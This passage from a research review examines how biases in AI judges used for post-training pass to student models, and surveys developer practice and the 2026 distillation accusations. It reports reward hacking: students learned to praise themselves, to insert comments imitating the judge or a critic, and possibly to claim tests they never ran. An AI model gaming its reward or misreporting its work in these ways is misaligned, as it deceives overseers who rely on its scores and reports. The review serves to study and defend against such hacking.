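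A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions it did so only 3 points more often. Correct knowledge hardly spread either, as training with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

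The judge's doubts about a whole category of questions did spread to the trained model. At the usual cut-off, a Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and its students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore had the judge accept only the 35% of answers it rated most likely to be correct. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of these cases, so it had learned to withhold the answers but had not forgotten them.

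Those 12 verdicts were enough to cause the loss. The researchers copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all 12 were rejections.

Training also exaggerated differences in how often judges rejected correct answers on different topics. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The student trained with it refused 89% and 5%, respectively. This effect wasn't visible in overall refusal rates. Students trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections at the same rate.

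Adding judges did not help, because they shared the doubt. With a majority vote of five judges, the two students still stopped giving the correct answer for 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had previously got right. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly warns that combining judges that score answers against rubrics reduces their individual quirks but not the biases they share. Discarding answers on which the judges disagree can also remove cases where only one judge flagged a safety problem.

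Human labels could expose such a fault, but only if they cover the category of question where it occurs. A random check of 75 of the 750 training answers would miss all 12 answers about former states more than a quarter of the time. The debiased loss that Xia and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because it estimates the judge's error from whatever pairs people have labelled. Yue and Vance recommend sorting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and sorting the student's refusals the same way afterward.

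An answer key can cause the same damage. On one dataset, the key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match. These errors occurred on all kinds of questions, and four of six Qwen students learned to answer every question with "I don't know."

Yue and Vance's alternative uses no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 agreed. On average, this worked as well as training with the answer key, and the students refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The votes stayed fixed throughout training, so the student could not raise its reward by making its answers more alike. The method still needs some labelled questions to set the threshold. With the threshold at 20, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower on one dataset than it did with the answer key, because it was often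 confidently wrong.

### Length, praise and formatting

A student can apply a style preference to any question. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the students also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The effect isn't always harmful. With the OLMo judge, Llama's answers on one dataset doubled in length, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong, perhaps partly because a longer answer is more likely to contain an accepted phrase.

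Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one stylistic preference at a time. They trained Qwen3 4B with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is a Qwen3.5 27B judge's score against a rubric, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the student began to collect the bonus without improving its answers. The table shows when this happened and how the student then scored on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

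| Planted preference | Training task | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Instructions | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |
| Blessings | Instructions | – | never | not reported |
| None | Health | – | – | 47.4 |
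| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 |
| A fixed format | Health | – | never | not reported |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers early in training. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Students generally found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, presumably because ordinary training already made those answers more likely. There were only six cases, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

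Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Both students ended up below their scores before training (31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health). A general benchmark with an AI judge didn't always show the harm. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising student trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the student trained without a planted bias.

The two null results probably reflect how rarely the students produced the rewarded feature. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which only five of the 76,800 answers a student wrote during training were of the kind its faulty judge would have rewarded, and the student never learned to exploit the fault. Such a result doesn't show that the judge is safe, since another student or set of prompts might produce the feature often. Blessings, for example, had no effect on the instruction task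 but led to hacking within 68 steps on health questions.

There is much less evidence on political and cultural slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The gap was larger in bigger models, although those models also differed in their training data. The paper measured only the reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the slant a student would learn. *Aligning to What?* (2025) studied dialect bias and found that preference training Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on several datasets left most of the bias from pretraining in place. Training only on text in African American English shifted the model's associations slightly. Neither paper deliberately introduced a slant into a judge and tested whether a student learned it.

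### Wrong answers that look right

A judge may also accept wrong answers because they look plausible, and training on its verdicts can make such answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B judge its own answers to grade-school arithmetic problems and trained it on the verdicts with DPO. The model answered without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

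Judges from other developers also missed the new mistakes. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three approved it. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Using the panel's verdicts as the training reward didn't solve the problem.

Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the student's did help, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. The rate stayed at zero when Zhou used this judge for training. The judge could solve most of these problems by itself, so it had a reliable answer to compare with the student's. The method should help less with problems the judge can't solve, and it doesn't directly apply to questions with many good answers.

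The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the student's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate student leaves less room for this kind of hacking. When Zhou's model reasoned step by step and got 84% of its answers right, the gap was only 9 points. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of judge and student. The strength of this relationship is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

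Rubrics are meant to make judging more precise by dividing quality into separate criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a group of frontier models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In many of the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several requirements after finding only some of them.

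A good judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that even when the strong judge was used in training, frontier models assessing the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. No people compared the answers, so the preference for the untrained model is an AI judgement.

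*Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which students exploited training judges of every size when the judges could not reason. Giving the judges the ability to reason did not solve the problem. Students trained with reasoning judges learned answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A high score from a separate, stronger judge therefore does not rule out hacking.

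### Training with an opposing debater

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the judge an argument against each answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The training rewards came only from the judge, but the researchers used known answers to measure accuracy.

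They measured the judge's agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward and the MCC are both 0.69. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and the judge accepts 24 of them instead of 6, the reward rises to 0.87 while the MCC falls to 0.14.

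Training with a single answerer followed this pattern. The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the answers' accuracy declined after an early peak. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

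In the debate version, the same model writes a solution as the answerer and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If the answerer wins six votes, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The critic therefore gains by pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

Debate kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer and largely prevented the later fall in accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the single answerer and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Preventing the later fall matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

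Slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the answerer. A single-answerer run at the same lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critics wrote very long objections and won on almost every prompt. Limits of 50 to 150 words made the contest even again, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and errors. Letting the answerer reply made the weaker judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply.

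Two simpler remedies made the results worse. Students hacked the judge faster when it chose between two solutions instead of assessing one. When solutions were broken into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues also cite similar work by another group in which debate training raised accuracy while hacking got worse. They haven't tested debate on questions without a checkable answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

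### Traits that pass through preference labels

In the experiments described so far, the judge's fault was visible in the answers it rewarded. Models can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model made to prefer a particular animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

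*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone can carry such a trait. It used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as a neutral student and another as the judge. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence. Each continuation was scored by how much more likely the judge was to produce it when the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The continuation with the largest increase was labelled the winner and the one with the smallest the loser.

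For comparison, the researchers trained a control student on a neutral judge's choices and another student on the biased judge's labels with winners and losers swapped. They then asked each student multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows the DPO results, apparently in percentage points.

| Animal | Judge's labels, against control | Swapped labels, against control | Total difference | Total after a second round |
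|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For cats and lions, students trained on the judge's labels moved towards the animal, and those trained on the swapped labels moved away from it. SFT on the winners had smaller effects, with total differences of 1.2 to 2.3 points. In a second round, the trained students wrote new sequences and the judge labelled them. For all three animals, the total difference grew with SFT but shrank with DPO, so the claim in the paper's abstract that transfer strengthens over rounds holds only for SFT.

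The effect was weak or absent with a more ordinary judge that read two continuations and stated a choice. When this judge's bias came only from its instructions, the student trained on its labels preferred the animal more than the swapped-label student did on 0%, 12% and 34% of the 50 questions, depending on the animal. Figures below 50% mean the students moved in the opposite direction to the judge's bias. The reported margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so random drift during training could account for part of the results.

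### Traits that pass through scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, controlled for this drift by training students in pairs. The students in each pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but their judges preferred different animals. The students were copies of Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B. They wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and each list was scored by how probable it was under the judge model. In most experiments, the judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer an animal.

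Training used GRPO, which here subtracts the average score of eight attempts at the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $A(c)$, is positive for lists that the judge scored above average. Let $B$ be the student's log-probability of naming the first judge's animal minus that of naming the second judge's. Kim and Choi approximate the difference that one update makes between the paired students as

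$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i),\qquad d(c)=\frac{A_1(c)-A_2(c)}{2}$$

$S$ is half the difference between the two students' changes in $B$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from the two judges, and $k(c)$ measures how far learning to write list $c$ also moves the student towards the first animal.

Suppose $d$ is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If $k$ is 2 for the first and −1 for the second, the sum is 0.3 and the preference moves in the judges' direction. Swapping the two values of $k$ makes the sum −0.3 and moves the preference the opposite way. The judge's trait therefore has to affect its scores in a way that matches how this particular student learns. The shifts must also accumulate over training and reach the words the student would use in an answer.

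Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and animal pair, and excluded two because too few lists were valid. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 combinations and narrowly missed the threshold in another. In two of the combinations, they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall. The approximation helps explain which combinations show more transfer, but it can't predict the outcome of a single run.

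The effects were small. In the 18 combinations, 80 training steps changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 2% to 18%. The researchers also sampled answers for 12 combinations, and the choice of animal shifted in two of them, by less than one percentage point. With that many tests, chance could explain both shifts.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, the students had moved toward the trait the judge favoured in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two. In three combinations, the students' answers about their own manner also shifted toward that trait, by up to one percentage point. These traits matter more than a favourite animal, and reading the training data would not reveal them, because the lists contain neither the trait nor its opposite.

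The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They also detected none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected the animal, but the judges favoured different lists. Transfer through scores therefore seems to depend on the judge and student sharing a base model, although the tests could have missed small effects.

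A teacher's preferences can pass to a different model when the student has more to learn from. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students directly on a teacher's number sequences. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% did. Among the students that passed this test, the typical gain in preference for the animal was 35 percentage points with the same model and 2.5 points between the two families.

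When a small student is trained with an unrelated frontier model as judge, the risk of passing on hidden traits is probably greater from text the frontier model writes than from its labels. A self-rewarding model shares its base model with the judge, but the judge has no separate trait to pass on unless its instructions or training give it one.

### Judges whose faults are unknown

A developer with an ordinary judge has to search the student for faults without knowing what is wrong, unlike researchers who planted the fault themselves. Some checks make this search easier. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers and scores from their six hacked runs without telling it which preferences they had planted. By comparing early and late answers, the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a combined 120 steps. Two simpler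 monitors, which checked the answers step by step, each missed the hacking in three runs. Every run had only one planted fault, so the agent may do worse when several faults develop together.

Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop should shrink as the student learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the frontier models' judgments stopped showing improvement, while the training reward continued to rise. The method can show when learning has stalled, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

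Other checks depend on someone suspecting the right fault. Kim and Choi propose testing a judge's scores for a list of named traits before training, but this test can't detect a trait that isn't on the list. Yue and Vance's method finds a lost category only if the developer sorts the questions in a way that separates that category from the others.

Planting a fault in a judge shows that it can pass to the student, but not how common such faults are in ordinary judges. The doubt about former states is better evidence of that because nobody planted it. All four judges in the main comparison, each from a different developer, had it when set to be strict. An untested judge therefore probably has similar blind spots. Developers can look for them by keeping some questions with human-checked answers out of training and comparing the student's results on them in each category before and after training.

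## What developers report about their own practice

The developers that publish the most about post-training all describe using AI judges at some stage of it. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments, because each company chooses what to disclose and usually changes many parts of training between models. A technical report may name the judge and the number of pairs without showing how the model would have turned out with human labels or no labels.

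### Closed models

Anthropic now trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, that is much longer than the list of principles it used in 2022. The company explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the document to write conversations where it might be relevant, write answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later versions. As in self-rewarding, one family of models supplies both the text and the preferences, though people write the constitution.

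The explanation doesn't give the number of rankings or the share of human labels, and it reports no test of what the rankings add. An earlier post, from 2024, gives more detail about training Claude's character. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, gave several answers to each and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. A preference model was trained on these rankings. Researchers chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

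Such a document can also shape a model without rankings. In experiments, Anthropic's alignment researchers trained a base model on documents written by language models, including some about who Claude is. This training uses no preference labels, so one can't tell from Claude's behaviour how well the rankings work. Other developers could test that, because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to use for any purpose, including as instructions for a judge.

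OpenAI's fullest account, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), concerns safety training. A model answered prompts that included the relevant safety policy. A judge model, also given the policy, filtered the answers, and the student model learned from those that passed, with the policy removed from the prompts. During reinforcement learning, the judge scored the student's new answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, because rewarding that reasoning might have taught the student to write deceptive reasoning. People wrote the policies but did not have to write or label the answers.

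Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes a reward that combines a model trained on human preferences with a "critic", a prompted model that grades answers against set rubrics. The report doesn't give the weight of each part, so the critic could be a small correction or most of the signal. Both companies have since released several newer models, which they may have trained differently.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

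The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data and code as well as its models, which makes its preference stages much easier to follow. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) largely followed UltraFeedback's method, with GPT-4o as the judge. They added answers from their own SFT model so that some of the data was on-policy. They trained the 8B model on about 270,000 pairs, using a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

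The team also compared judges, which few developers do publicly. General chat models trained on labels from three strong judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, performed about equally well. The comparison covered one training recipe and did not include human labels.

A year later, the same laboratory stopped using a judge for part of the process. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), every winning answer came from Qwen3 32B and every losing answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Olmo's 32B reasoning model trained on roughly 200,000 such pairs. Further SFT on the winning answers alone made the student model worse, so the improvement came from the contrast with the weak answers.

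The version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning kept a judge for some of its data. The team first updated the Tülu 3 method by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers, but the new data was no better than the old. The newer models all wrote good answers, which probably left too little difference between winners and losers. Results improved when the team added weaker models and used the worst answer as the loser. The team also limited the length difference between the two answers in chat pairs to 100 tokens, to keep the student from learning to write longer answers.

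The failed upgrade is some of the most useful evidence in these reports because it shows that a better judge can't make up for answers that are nearly all alike. It also fits the independent DNO ablations, in which requiring wider rating gaps didn't hurt results even though it left far fewer pairs.

### Judges that write their own criteria

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used its model as its own judge for open-ended tasks. According to the *Kimi K2* report (2025), the model writes several answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. A second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids opening with praise or explaining why the answer is good. Human annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

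Before this stage, the judge is trained on a mixture of public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training on results from tasks that a program can check. Moonshot's aim is for this training to improve its judgement on tasks that a program can't check. Ordinary self-rewarding lacks this source of correction, although learning to judge arithmetic may not help the judge much in assessing tone. The company acknowledges that its rubrics can favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. Forbidding hedges and self-justification can prevent one kind of reward hacking but can also introduce this bias.

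DeepSeek has published more than most companies about its judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving a score. For each prompt, it proposes criteria, criticises the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Running it several times and adding the scores distinguishes more finely between answers. If three runs score two answers 7 and 5, 6 and 6, then 8 and 5, the totals are 21 and 16. A second model can discard poor evaluations before the scores are added. With 32 runs per comparison, the 27-billion-parameter judge performed about as well on a reward benchmark as a 671-billion-parameter one run once.

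To train DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to label pairs of answers for a helpfulness reward model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. DeepSeek averaged the scores and kept only the roughly 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the two answers' scores. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on about 106,000 prompts whose answers were marked safe or unsafe.

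DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) describes a generative reward model that uses a separate rubric for each prompt on general tasks, but doesn't say how much the rubrics helped.

Alibaba's *Qwen3* report (2025) describes three kinds of reward, which depend on what is known about the task. If the instructions have exact requirements, a program checks whether the answer meets them. If there is a reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B compares the student's answer with it, which avoids rejecting correct answers for their wording. If there is no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences gives the score. People therefore still supply the signal for the most open-ended tasks, whereas Moonshot uses its model's own comparisons for them.

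NVIDIA also starts from human labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a large Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 and other data to reason about two answers and predict people's ratings. This judge then compared Nemotron's answers in a circle, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on back to the first. Sixteen answers need 16 comparisons this way, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The method combines human and AI feedback, since people decide what the judge should prefer and the judge applies those preferences to far more answers than people could read.

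### Rubrics for long tasks

An agent may make dozens of searches, edits and tool calls before it finishes a task. Asking a judge which of two such runs is better gives it a great deal to read and little idea of what to look for. A rubric divides the question into smaller ones:

$$r(x,z)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,z)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $z$ is the full record of the run on task $x$, $s_i$ is 1 if the run meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight.

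Suppose an agent must find the cheapest supplier and send a client a summary. The rubric gives 3 points for the right price, 3 for asking permission before sending, 2 for citing a source and 2 for clear writing. A run that does everything except cite a source scores 0.8, and one that does everything except ask permission scores 0.7. A program could check the price and the permission, leaving only the citation and the writing to the judge.

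Moonshot used rubrics of this kind to make training data for Kimi K2. It built simulated tools and users, generated tasks with a rubric for each, and used a judge to keep only the runs that met the criteria. Moonshot then trained the student to imitate those runs, so a mistake by the judge affected which examples the student copied but didn't create a reward it could exploit.

When the rubric score is the reward in reinforcement learning, two problems grow with the length of the task. First, the score covers the whole run, so a good result also reinforces any wasted or careless steps. Second, the judge has to find the relevant evidence. If it reads only the agent's final summary, the agent can earn points by claiming to have run a test it never ran. Reading the full record is expensive. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading 200,000 tokens once would cost \$1.60, not counting the judge's reasoning.

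### Why mathematics and code moved to checkable rewards

Developers can check mathematics answers against known solutions and code against tests, so these tasks don't need a preference judge. Tülu 3 used rewards based on such checks after its preference stage, for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. It avoided neural reward models there because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

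A checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer is, so developers can train against it for much longer before the reward stops tracking correctness. It also takes little enough compute to run on every attempt. Checkers still make mistakes, such as accepting incorrect code because the tests are incomplete, but developers can usually find and fix a faulty rule more easily than a bias in a judge model.

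Developers still use AI judges in mathematics when the final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't check. A verifier model scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and another model checked whether the faults it reported were real. Experts scored the first proofs used to train the verifier, but automatic labels fully replaced theirs in the last two rounds. For Olmo 3, programs checked mathematics and code, while Qwen3 32B judged chat responses.

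### What the terms of use allow

A developer who uses a closed model as a judge also has to consider the provider's terms. In late 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services to build a competing product, including to train competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar rule.

None of these versions exempted scores or rankings. OpenAI treated whatever the service returned in response to an input as output, which on an ordinary reading includes a rating of 4 or the letter A. The Anthropic and Google terms restricted what customers could use the service for, so the form of the reply hardly matters. OpenAI's business terms allowed customers to develop models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models. A reward model kept in-house might qualify,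 but a competing chat model trained against it probably would not.

Most of these restrictions don't apply to open-weight judges. Qwen3's licence allows developers to train other models on its output, and Meta has allowed the same for Llama since version 3.1, provided the new model's name includes "Llama".

The Frontier Model Forum, the major laboratories' joint body, treats grading as a possible way to copy a model. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* describes asking a strong model to explain its full evaluation, including its criteria and how it weighs them, and training another model on the explanation. The Forum contrasts this with receiving only a score. The distinction makes technical sense, since a score carries very little information and a written critique is a sample of the model's reasoning. The brief describes a threat and doesn't change any company's contract. The Forum also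 acknowledges that each method has harmless uses, which makes abuse hard to detect.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused more companies and said that two of them had used Claude as a judge. The table combines both sets of figures.

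| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Grading alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | over 150,000 | Rubric scores for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | over 3.4 million | None described |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | over 13 million | None described |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | over 400,000 | Judging the quality of some answers |
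| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | None described |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | None described |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | over 3.4 million | Judging outputs, scoring training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | over 12.1 million | None described |

Most of the alleged activity concerned Claude's text, especially its reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges were for grading. It alleges that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also alleges that Zhipu had Claude Opus 4.6 grade answers taken from another American company's model, which would make one closed model the teacher and another the judge.

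Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report as very small for training a language model. That is fair if the exchanges were used as training text, but labelling a preference dataset takes fewer. If a third of them, or 50,000, each rated several answers at once, DeepSeek could have labelled a dataset almost as large as UltraFeedback. If the judge's scores were instead used as a live reward during reinforcement learning, 50,000 of them would have been enough for only about 390 updates at the batch size Lee and colleagues used.

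Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It has not published data that would let outsiders check this. It also competes with the accused companies, and its February post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it supports. Other American companies report similar activity. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described disclosures by OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that in September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

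In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). That allegation goes further than Anthropic's September report, which describes campaigns against its Opus models and, in its case studies, names Fable only as a target that Zhipu tried and gave up on. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claim lacked evidence and pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

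China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in September, said distillation was common practice among developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered an earlier accusation in June. The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but its reply doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

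The US government has mostly issued warnings. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, a White House memo in April described industrial-scale campaigns, and a bill to identify and punish them passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously that month. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek but the administration had held off. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. CyberScoop reported that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

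The companies' own safeguards may be having more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's next flagship model missed its planned November release. If that is right, Z.ai was relying significantly on American models, though it is unclear from the delay whether it needed their answers, reasoning or grades.
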